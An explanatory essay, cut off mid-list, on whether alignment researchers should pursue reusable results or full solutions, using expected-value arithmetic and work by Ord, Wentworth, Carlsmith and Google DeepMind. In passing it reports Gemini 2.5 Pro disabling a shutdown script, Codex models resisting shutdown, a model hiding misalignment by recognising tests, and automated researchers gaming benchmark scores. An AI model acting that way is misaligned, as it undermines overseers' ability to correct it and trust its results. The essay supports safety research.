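# Should alignment researchers deliberately aim for results that stay useful across many scenarios?

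## The choice between a complete solution and results with many uses

Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend and to prevent misalignment, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value. Most of the worry concerns systems far more capable than people, which might resist shutdown or mislead their developers, and which nobody could then bring back under control. Such systems do not exist yet, and nobody knows what they will look like. A researcher can respond by seeking a complete solution, or by looking for results that would help in many different futures and accepting that none of them will solve the whole problem.

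A team of five researchers who study the insides of AI models might have funding for two years. One of them wants to work out everything that a particular language model computes, from input to output, because a team that could do this could check directly whether a model had a hidden aim. Success would be worth more than anything else on their list. But if the account is only three-quarters complete when the money runs out, the team can't do that check and is left with the tools and ideas it picked up along the way. A colleague would rather build a cheap detector for lying and a public test for such detectors. The team could probably finish both in a year, though neither would show that a model is safe.

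### Which future to prepare for

Forecasts offer the team little guidance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described four ways AI could develop by 2030, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues presented all four as plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. If it slows, they become useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills. If it continues at its recent pace, they complete computer-based professional tasks that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise the broad goals they work towards.

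Researchers don't know what kind of AI system will be built, how much time is left, how hard alignment will be or who will be in charge. A scenario is one possible combination of these. If progress is slow and a cautious company runs the project, the lie detector might be one check among dozens. If progress is fast, it might be the only check ready in time, or it might be useless because the system has learned to conceal what the detector measures. Even a rough division into four speeds, three levels of difficulty and two kinds of developer gives 24 scenarios, so a project that helps in only one of them has to help a great deal there to be worth choosing.

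### What a full solution would have to do

A full solution is a method that would make a very capable AI system reliably safe without help from other safeguards, and that its developers could justify before deployment. A detector that depends on a second safeguard to catch what it misses is not a full solution. Neither is a method that passes every test people devise but fails on a system clever enough to recognise tests. Justifying it before deployment would require something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in the setting where people will use it.

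Much of the research aimed at guarantees of this kind is mathematical. *Expert Survey* (2025), which sorts research areas in AI reliability and security, groups several under provable safety, including decision theory and formal verification (proving that a system meets a stated specification). The complete account of a network that the first researcher wants might also lead to such guarantees.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets the bar differently. On his account people have solved the problem if they meet four conditions:

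- they have avoided a loss of control to AI systems;
- they have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than any expert at nearly every cognitive task;
- they have built superintelligent agents;
- they can safely get those agents to do their main useful work.

He deliberately does not require the solution to work for the most powerful systems possible, keep up with the most reckless competitor or last forever. One reason is that the first safe superintelligent systems could help with whatever comes next.

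These conditions describe an outcome, whereas a full solution is a method. The difference matters to the team because a patchwork of partial safeguards could, with some luck, bring about Carlsmith's outcome without anyone ever having a full solution. A commenter makes roughly this claim about several current lines of work in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in 2025. The commenter argues that such work could determine whether a catastrophe happens, though perhaps nobody could know beforehand that it would succeed. Carlsmith also counts ways to avoid failure without a solution. People could decline to build superintelligent agents, or build them but use them only for a limited range of tasks. Partial results could also help with either of these approaches.

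A full solution may not exist, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues. If so, a team that pursues one is in effect choosing which partial results it will be left with.

### Activations and interpretability

Many of the best-documented attempts at reuse come from research on the inner workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind current general-purpose AI. A network consists of nodes in layers, and text enters it as lists of numbers. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple adjustment, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. A layer therefore turns an incoming list *a* into *f*(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants and *f* is the adjustment. Language models also contain other kinds of step, but this is the basic pattern.

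Training changes the weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from each input, so they vary with the input. A model that answers one question about Paris and another about prime numbers has the same weights both times but different activations.

Developers can read every one of these numbers but mostly do not know what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. For example, one small network learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only afterwards.

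Interpretability researchers try to understand or explain what a model does. In mechanistic interpretability, they do this using the model's weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts, propose a role for each part and then test the proposals. In concept-based interpretability, they start from an idea such as deception and look for internal activity that corresponds to it. The first step of reverse engineering is already difficult, because single neurons, the most obvious parts, often respond to several unrelated things. So researchers also look for directions, which are patterns spread across many activations.

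Directions make two simple tools possible. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and flags something such as deception when the total passes a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Interpretability is a natural test case for reuse because many safety plans include it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for AI with broadly human-level abilities, lists several uses interpretability could have if the field succeeds. It could expose a misaligned system that passes tests by appearing aligned, check whether a model's explanation of an answer matches the reasoning that produced the answer, and give human overseers information about that reasoning. According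 to the plan, interpretability had not yet enabled applications like these as of April 2025.

### What counts as a reusable output

A reusable output is a concept, theorem, tool, dataset, test setting or skill that helps in several scenarios, even if the project that produced it fails. Three-quarters of a complete account of a network, however general, would not qualify if it were useless until someone supplied the last quarter.

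One example is the concept of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons are so hard to read. Google DeepMind names it as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across different network designs. Researchers can use the idea regardless of what its originators hoped to achieve with it.

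The procedure for building a probe is the same whether it detects lying or requests for help with a weapon; only the training examples change. The team's lie detector might well be a probe, in which case the code for building it would be more reusable than the detector itself.

Marks and colleagues created a test setting that other researchers can reuse. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Any method for finding hidden goals can be tried on the same test. Google DeepMind praises the experiment but points out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task amounted to a clever text search. When many researchers reuse a test setting, a flaw like this can affect all their results.

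Skills can also have many uses, though they are harder to put in a paper. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers at the company then subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They could do this without a deep explanation of the model because they had practice in working with activations, which they had acquired for other reasons.

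Researchers should test the claim that a result helps in several scenarios, but in machine learning they seldom do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticizes the way findings that hold only under narrow conditions become accepted as fact, and recommends that every result come with a blunt statement of those conditions. For a result meant to be reused, this statement helps other teams judge where and how they can use it. A probe that works on one model in English may be worth having, but the next team needs to know that nobody has tried it on anything else.

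A byproduct is a useful result that was not the project's main goal, whether or not the researchers planned for it. The word describes how a result came about, while "reusable" describes how widely it helps. The public test for lie detectors would be reusable but not a byproduct, because building it was the main goal. A script that cleans up one company's data format may be a byproduct that nobody outside the company wants.

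### Reusable, incremental and useful soon

Reusable research need not be modest or quick, although its supporters often praise it for these qualities and its critics attack it for them. Research is modest, or incremental, if it aims to reduce risk partially rather than solve the whole problem, and it is quick if its results can be used soon.

Suppose a mathematician proves that agents of a certain design will always resist changes to their goals. She was looking for a full solution, so her work was not incremental, and it may help nobody for ten years. The theorem is still reusable, because engineers with quite different plans can use it to rule that design out.

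Incremental work can also lack the other two properties. Some future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of readable words. Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but thinks they are too hard to picture in advance to study productively. If a team guessed at one design and built a detector for it, the detector would at best reduce part of the risk, and it would do so late and only if the guess was right.

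A result that is useful right away may not work on other models. Google DeepMind investigated why its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute precedence, and Gemini then always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, OpenAI's systems for programming, occasionally resisted even with that instruction. The fix was therefore only partly reusable, but researchers can follow the same procedure of reading the reasoning, forming a hypothesis, changing the prompt and checking again with any model that reasons in readable words.

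Another difficulty with incremental work is that partial reductions of risk may not add up. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous act in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same acts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are close to the second case, because they share almost all their ways of failing. Reusing safeguards doesn't fix this, and could make it worse if every developer adopts the same one and therefore misses the same dangerous acts.

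### Three policies

The team has more than two options, because wanting a full solution and caring about reuse are compatible up to a point.

1. **Bet on a full solution and accept whatever is left over.** The team picks each task by asking what the complete account of the network still lacks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its earlier approach in similar terms: its main focus was on getting closer to general, deep understanding, and it thinks that some practically useful tools came out of the work anyway.
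2. **Bet on a full solution but design the parts to be useful alone.** The destination is the same, but the team orders the work so that each stage yields something that others can use, with code and a statement of limits. This costs time, and it tempts the team towards parts that package well. Google DeepMind accepts that ambitious and practical aims can go together, provided that researchers can show their findings to be true and important.
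3. **Choose projects for reuse from the start.** The team asks of each candidate how many scenarios it would help in, and drops those that need one particular future. One version of this is to begin in what Google DeepMind calls a "robustly useful setting", a research setting that looks valuable from several perspectives and not just under one theory of change (the chain of steps by which research is meant to lead to a better outcome). Models that reason at length before they answer are one of its examples.

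The policies can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a team following any of them might publish the same probe. They lead to different choices when the two aims conflict. If the researchers reach a messy region of the network in month nine that matters for the complete account but would interest nobody else, the first policy has them start on it at once. Under the second, they finish and release the part they have before starting on it. Under the third, they leave it alone.

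### The next researcher or grant

The field as a whole can follow all three policies at once, and probably should, because no one knows much about which scenario is coming. Where the next researcher or grant should go depends on what everyone else is already doing, because the first team to attempt a complete account of a network adds something that the twentieth does not.

Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. But it thinks the marginal interpretability researcher should move towards practical tasks, because curiosity-driven science attracts more people than its value warrants. It says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

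The answer also depends on the researchers' access and skills. Google DeepMind's researchers can study unreleased models and their training records, and they say they consider this when choosing projects. Five people without such access, one of them a good mathematician, could agree with Google DeepMind about every fact in AI and still be right to spend their two years on something else.

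## How to compare the expected value of the two strategies

The team of five can put rough numbers on its choice. For each scenario it needs the probability *p* that the scenario comes about, the value *v* that the output would have there, and the chance *u* that the output exists in time, that someone uses it and that it still works. The expected value of the project is then

*V* = sum over all scenarios of *p* × *u* × *v*

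The team can change one estimate at a time and see whether its ranking of the two projects changes.

### A tie between a bet and a tool

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and value is in arbitrary units. There are four scenarios, each with a probability of 0.25. The complete account of the language model would be worth 100 in one scenario and nothing in the others, and the team has a 4% chance of finishing it in time. The expected value of this bet on a full solution is 0.25 × 0.04 × 100 = 1. The lie detector would be worth only 2, but it would be useful in all four scenarios and has a 50% chance of success in each, so its expected value is also 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.

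| Assumption changed | Full-solution bet | Reusable tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The failed bet leaves a residue with an expected worth of 0.5 | about 1.5 | 1 |
| Small gains count for nothing in two of the scenarios | 1 | 0.5 |
| Others would have produced the tool halfway through the period of need | 1 | 0.5 |

The residue is whatever the team can still use if the account stays unfinished, and Google DeepMind's experience suggests that it is more than zero. Small gains might be worthless if an AI system is capable enough to defeat any detector that takes little compute to run. The last row credits the team only for what others wouldn't have done anyway. If another team would have released the same detector halfway through the years in which people need one, this team gets credit for only the first half of those years. The bet needs the same correction, but a smaller one if hardly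 anyone else is attempting that work.

The estimate for detectors is much better than the estimate for a complete account of a large language model. Researchers who have built several detectors can tell whether a new one has a 50% or a 20% chance of success. Nobody has completed an account of a large language model, so nobody can tell whether the chance of success is 4% or 1%, and the bet's expected value is four times as high at 4% as at 1%.

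### From research progress to survival

The example treats fifty gains of 2 points as equal to one gain of 100. Whether they are equal depends on how humanity's chance of survival changes with progress in alignment research.

If each step of research progress adds the same amount to the chance of survival, only the total progress matters. If there is a threshold, progress doesn't help until research reaches the required level, at which point the problem is solved. In that case, a tool matters only if it enables the field to reach that level.

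Small gains can still have value when survival depends on crossing a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of progress, each unit has a 1% chance of being the one that crosses it, so the expected gain is the same as if the chance of survival rose in proportion to progress. Small gains lose their value if the threshold is probably far away or the field has already passed it. If the threshold most likely lies in a middle region, the chance of survival follows an S-curve as research progresses.

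The S-curve is usually a logistic curve. An early use of the term in this context is *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. On this curve, each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of failure. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a 1% chance about −4.6.

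Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a formula for the gain from a small amount of effort: α × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of success before the effort and α is how far the effort moves the log-odds. The gain is largest when *s* is 50% and shrinks as *s* approaches 0% or 100%. The table assumes, again for illustration, that the lie detector adds 0.1 to the log-odds and a full solution adds 5.

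| Chance of survival beforehand | Gain from the tool (percentage points) | Gain from the full solution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 59 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 84 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 49 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 |

The full solution is worth about 20 of these tools if the chance of survival is even, and more than 500 if it is 1%. But pessimists need not dismiss the tools, because fifty of them would move the log-odds as far as the full solution does, provided their effects add up. The early ones hardly change the chance of survival, but they bring the field to a steeper part of the curve, where later ones raise it more. A pessimist should therefore value one tool more when more of them are likely to follow.

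The meaning of a 50% chance also matters. Forethought compares a city council whose members are undecided with one that will follow a decision the mayor has already made, which outsiders don't know. An outsider would give the vote even odds in both cases, but lobbying would probably achieve more with the undecided council. In Forethought's model, the expected gain is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance, where *m* is the average of the chances one considers possible and the variance measures how spread out they are.

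Suppose the true chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average is still 50%, but the tool now adds only about 0.1 percentage points instead of 2.5. The full solution loses a much smaller share of its expected gain, which falls from 49 points to 30, because it would still make a large difference if the true chance were 1%.

Forethought built this model for a different question: how much people can influence whether humanity, if it survives, achieves a mostly great future. Its best guess is that uncertainty about the difficulty reduces the expected gain from trying to influence this by about 60%. It expects a smaller reduction for survival, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence that survival isn't guaranteed. Forethought warns that the model is most useful when a unit of effort changes the log-odds of success by roughly the same amount however hard the problem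 is. Work on a lie detector may well fail to meet this condition, since the detector could work on easy cases and not work at all on hard ones.

In a dispute with Richard Ngo in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah likewise expects many partial improvements to help in the middle of a logistic curve. He makes an exception for the case where the problem is either almost certainly easy or almost certainly hopeless and nobody knows which.

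### Rare successes and crowded fields

Payoffs are heavy-tailed when a few projects account for most of the total value. Google DeepMind accepts that basic science might have heavy-tailed payoffs, with the most important insights coming from exploration whose results nobody could have predicted. Its interpretability researchers disagree about how much to prioritize such work.

When payoffs are heavy-tailed, a track record is hard to interpret. The bet in the example has a 1% chance of paying off overall, because the right scenario has to occur and the work then has only a 4% chance of success. Someone who looks back at twenty independent bets like this has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, which is also what they would see if such bets were worthless. It would take about 300 bets to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. A run of failed ambitious projects is therefore weak evidence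 against the next one, though its supporters also have little evidence for it.

The value of a tool depends on how many similar tools there are. If a second team builds an equivalent lie detector with its own 50% chance, it helps only if the first team fails, so its expected value is 0.5. A third is worth 0.25. Bets on different full solutions lose value more slowly, because the other bets will probably fail. The second such bet is worth 0.96 and the tenth 0.69. With these numbers, one team out of ten should work on the detector and nine on full solutions.

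That result assumes that the detectors are interchangeable, but nine teams that build quite different tools might each add a full point. It also assumes that the bets succeed or fail independently, but nine attempts at a full solution will all fail if they share a mistaken assumption.

A field can pursue both kinds of project more easily than one person can. A researcher who spends half her time on proofs and half on detectors may finish neither, and one who has nothing to show for four years of work may struggle to get another grant. A funder with a hundred grants can accept that most of them will fail, but still has to spread them across scenarios. If all hundred projects are useful only in the same scenario, which has a probability of 25%, there is at least a 75% chance that none of them will be useful. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about when AI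 will transform the world. He thinks uncertainty about this date should affect what each person does, and should affect people's shared portfolio of work even more.

### How long an output stays useful

*u* depends largely on timing. The team can take credit for its detector from when people first need one until the detector stops working, someone else would have built it or the need ends, whichever comes first. Suppose people need a detector from the start of year three to the end of year six. The team's detector works until the end of year five, when developers switch to a new kind of model, and another team would have had one ready at the end of year four. The team can then take credit for two of the four years. Making the detector work on the new models would not increase this, because the credit ends when the other team would have finished. Building something that nobody else was about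 to build might add a lot.

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out the case for leaving specific research until later. Ord argues that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Some of her effort would be wasted if AI turned out not to be the most important danger, if she had worked on the wrong part of it, if mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or if she should have worked on regulation instead. Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. He also argues for waiting because people may later build tools that make the same research easier.

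Against this he sets several reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting:** if people are heading in the wrong direction, they gain more by finding out sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** someone who acquires a lasting skill early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth:** money can earn returns and supporters can recruit other supporters. Ord thinks an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
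- **Serial depth:** some research consists of many stages, and nobody can start one before finishing the stage before it.

Ord is least certain about serial depth, because it is unclear how many years ahead such research needs to start. General-purpose resources such as money and political influence are least affected by nearsightedness, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. Ord concludes that people should favour course setting, self-improvement and growth early on, and leave more of the direct work on particular dangers for later. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers.

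Reusable outputs fall somewhere between Ord's two categories, general-purpose resources and specific research. A probe that detects lies in one model is specific, while skill in training probes is closer to a general-purpose resource such as money. A programme of proofs that needs ten years of successive steps is also specific, but the time those steps take is a reason to start it now or not at all.

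How much of this still holds depends on how much time is left. When Ord wrote, expert surveys gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team thought human-level AI within two to five years was likely enough that they particularly valued work that would pay off by then. If they are right, researchers can't put off much specific work until later, and investments in growth have little time to compound. Someone who still expects to wait decades has reason to discount today's specific tools about as heavily as Ord did.

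### What automated researchers replace

The later tools that Ord mentioned now include AI systems that do research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The agents worked on one fault at a time:

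1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the fault.
2. Five others, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. An automated monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
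5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

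For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In audits by Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods the agents had optimised on only one did not generalise.

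Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

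However, the people were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either, as thirty runs with such an idea did about as well as thirty without. But all the agents had read a survey of earlier research, and when Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence, because they made only one run with the survey and one without. The agents' methods also drew heavily on published work. For jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with edits to the direction in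 a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had helped to discover that direction, so the automated researchers were reusing a human result.

In an early test on a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on about 2,400 examples gave that version an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The unfinished version had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, and the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

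Chen, Wen and Kirchner present the same work on Anthropic's blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and write that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper refers more cautiously to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations. It also warns that these are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody has checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to get a better score by chance. No such attempt became a reported method, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

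Automated research of this kind mainly threatens the value of human-made training methods for known, measurable faults. If agents could supply the team's tool after only 5% of the period in which it is needed, the value of the team's work in the worked example would fall from 1 to 0.05. Agents had done similar work earlier in the year. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fixes safety faults with minimal human help, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports using agents to work on supervising models smarter than people.

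Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. The team's public test for lie detectors could therefore stay useful for longer than its detector, because agents could use the test to develop better detectors. Even so, the test will eventually become too easy as models improve. Chen and colleagues also propose a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a test. Someone would still have to discover the fault, and agents have nothing to optimise against until a test for it exists.

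It is much harder to automate research when people can't reliably tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons why this could be worse than with human research:

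- optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch;
- agents' mistakes may not look like human ones;
- agents may rely on arguments that no human can evaluate;
- agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes.

There is already some evidence of this difficulty. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact and reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and that researchers who read them often got a wrong impression. The scores that agents were trying to raise often failed to capture the purpose of the alignment task.

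Deciding what to measure is part of research, and people may need to keep doing it. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met the specification. It took human-factors researchers from outside the field to introduce ideas such as mode confusion, in which a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing. An agent that optimised the engineers' measures would have had no reason to look for mode confusion.

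Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work to test and improve how people evaluate research, which would make more of it easier to automate. If he is right, many results that people produce won't stay useful for long, and people should concentrate on getting this process started safely. For now, a full solution is harder to automate than a training method, because no existing benchmark could establish that a system cleverer than its testers is safe. Automation therefore lowers the value of the tool in the worked example more than that of the bet, though this would change if agents learned to do the harder kind of research and people could check their work.

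### Scenarios missing from the sum

The sum includes only scenarios that the team has thought of. Suppose the team gives "something else" and each of the four original scenarios a probability of 20%. The expected values of the bet and the tool both fall to 0.8, before counting any value in the new scenario. If the tool has a one-in-ten chance of helping there and would again be worth 2, it gains only 0.04. To claim much more for unforeseen uses, the team would need evidence of how often they occur. Google DeepMind thinks that trying hard to understand today's most advanced systems is a fairly robust strategy even if later AI is fundamentally different, but admits that it is hard to work out which results will transfer.

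The example also assumes that no output does harm. If the lie detector led a company to deploy a dangerous system sooner, its value in that scenario would be negative. With a value of −2 in that scenario and 2 in the other three, the detector's expected value would fall from 1 to 0.5. A higher chance of the detector being used would also increase the expected loss in the harmful scenario.

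## Can researchers foresee what will be reused?

The team cannot list the scenarios it has failed to imagine, but it may still be able to choose work that would help in some of them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a way to do this in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). But Richard Ngo thinks almost nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful.

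### Robust bottlenecks

Wentworth compares becoming a doctor with building a solid-state amplifier in 1940, a device that strengthens an electrical signal using a solid material instead of a vacuum tube. A pupil who wants to become a doctor can follow known steps (college, medical school, residency). Someone who wanted to build the amplifier had no such list. Nobody had built one, the existing theories didn't work, and the first attempts failed because of mistaken assumptions that nobody could identify at the time.

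Wentworth thinks alignment resembles the amplifier. In such a field he treats a plan as a prediction about how things might go, and he expects reality to upset it. What he works on instead are robust bottlenecks, subproblems that people would have to solve under many different plans. His method comes down to four steps:

1. Sketch several plans that differ from each other.
2. List what each plan needs.
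3. Find the subproblems that appear on many of the lists.
4. Work on those, and keep working on them if the favourite plan changes.

The team of five could apply this to four plans for dealing with deceptive models. The entries are illustrative.

| Subproblem | Monitor a model in use | Audit a model before release | Train a model not to deceive | Complete account of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
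| Examples in which people know whether the model is deceiving them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a check |
| A detector cheap enough to run on every answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| A training method that doesn't teach the model to hide its deception | No | No | Yes | No |
| A role for every component of the network | No | No | No | Yes |

The team would start with the examples in the first row. It would need them for its public test of lie detectors anyway.

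For the amplifier, Wentworth would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Whenever a result looked strange, he would have worked out which variables to control to reproduce it. Then he would have looked for patterns and models that explained many results at once. These habits might have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon, the small impurities engineers add on purpose, and the surfaces where different materials meet, all of which turned out to matter. But Wentworth chose the example knowing how it ended, so it illustrates the method without testing whether someone in 1940 would have picked the right bottlenecks.

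A solution to a robust bottleneck may also not be reusable, because the plans that need it can fail for other reasons. Suppose each of three plans needs the same subproblem solved, along with three others of its own, and other people have an even chance of solving each of those. Once the team solves the shared subproblem, each plan has a one-in-eight chance of success, and the chance that at least one works is 33%. If the other subproblems are nearly hopeless, the team's solution is worth almost nothing however many plans need it. The examples of known deception are safer in this respect, because a team can use them to test a detector whether or not any of the four plans succeeds.

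### From imagined plans to unimagined ones

The method depends on Wentworth's argument in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that a subproblem shared by many of the plans people have thought of is more likely to matter for the plans they haven't, including whatever actually happens.

A standard formula shows how strong this inference could be. If someone draws plans at random from all the possible ones, starts with no idea how common a certain need is, and finds it in all of the first *n* plans, the chance that the next plan has the same need is

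(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After eight plans the chance is 90%. That figure assumes the plans are drawn at random, but they come from a few people who have read the same things. If the eight plans are variations on two ideas, *n* is closer to two and the chance falls to about 75%. Adding a ninth variation on the same ideas doesn't raise it.

The method's main weakness is that all the plans a person can imagine may share a blind spot. Each of the team's four plans assumes that one model does the deceiving. If the danger came from a large group of models, each honest about its own small task, the team's examples might be useless, and the team could not have learned this from the table.

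Something similar may already have happened with the written reasoning of language models. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous, and they were surprised by how well simply reading its reasoning worked. Few plans from before the era of language models probably listed keeping the reasoning readable as a bottleneck, because few people expected powerful systems to write their reasoning in English.

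A researcher can reduce the problem by collecting plans from people who disagree with her, and by listing what would be needed for plans that she thinks will fail. These steps help only with assumptions that somebody rejects.

### What the method selected

In his first alignment plan, published at the end of 2021, Wentworth aimed to give an AI human values. Within a year he thought corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction from people) was probably a better target, provided the idea turned out to be coherent. Someone working through the original plan might have had to start again, but Wentworth made only small adjustments. He became slightly less interested in the mathematical form of human values and slightly more in the algorithms that pursue them, while his main topic remained abstraction.

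In his work on abstraction, he asks which structures in an environment many different learning systems will use as concepts. For example, "tree" is a natural abstraction if people and AI systems end up with much the same concept of a tree. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes a moderately good outcome in which researchers first understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. They then find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

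Wentworth argues that quite different approaches get stuck on abstraction:

- **Interpretability:** researchers tend to choose neurons or directions as the units of meaning because these are easy to measure. When one unit turns out to have several meanings, he takes this as a sign that they guessed at the units instead of discovering them. They also need a precise account of the human concept on the other side of the translation.
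- **Theory of agents within the world:** a bacterium makes copies of itself, but a mathematical definition that could pick out such a thing in a physics simulation has to settle what counts as a copy, since no two are identical atom for atom. He thinks this is about 80% of the problem.

He hopes for a result like mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. Even if a device's radio leakage has zero correlation with its secrets, an eavesdropper may still be able to recover them with more complicated statistics. If the mutual information is zero, no method can recover the secrets from the leakage. Claude Shannon developed this mathematics for communication systems in the 1940s, and people have since used it in many other fields, which makes it a good example of a reusable theorem.

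Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, still considers natural abstraction the most robust bottleneck, but his work on it has moved. In 2023 and 2024 he concentrated on natural latents, which a gas in a box illustrates. Collisions quickly make the motion of each molecule unpredictable, so after a short time an observer can predict the gas about as well from its energy, volume and number of molecules as from anything else it is feasible to know. The energy satisfies two conditions:

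- **Redundancy:** an observer can estimate it from many different parts of the gas.
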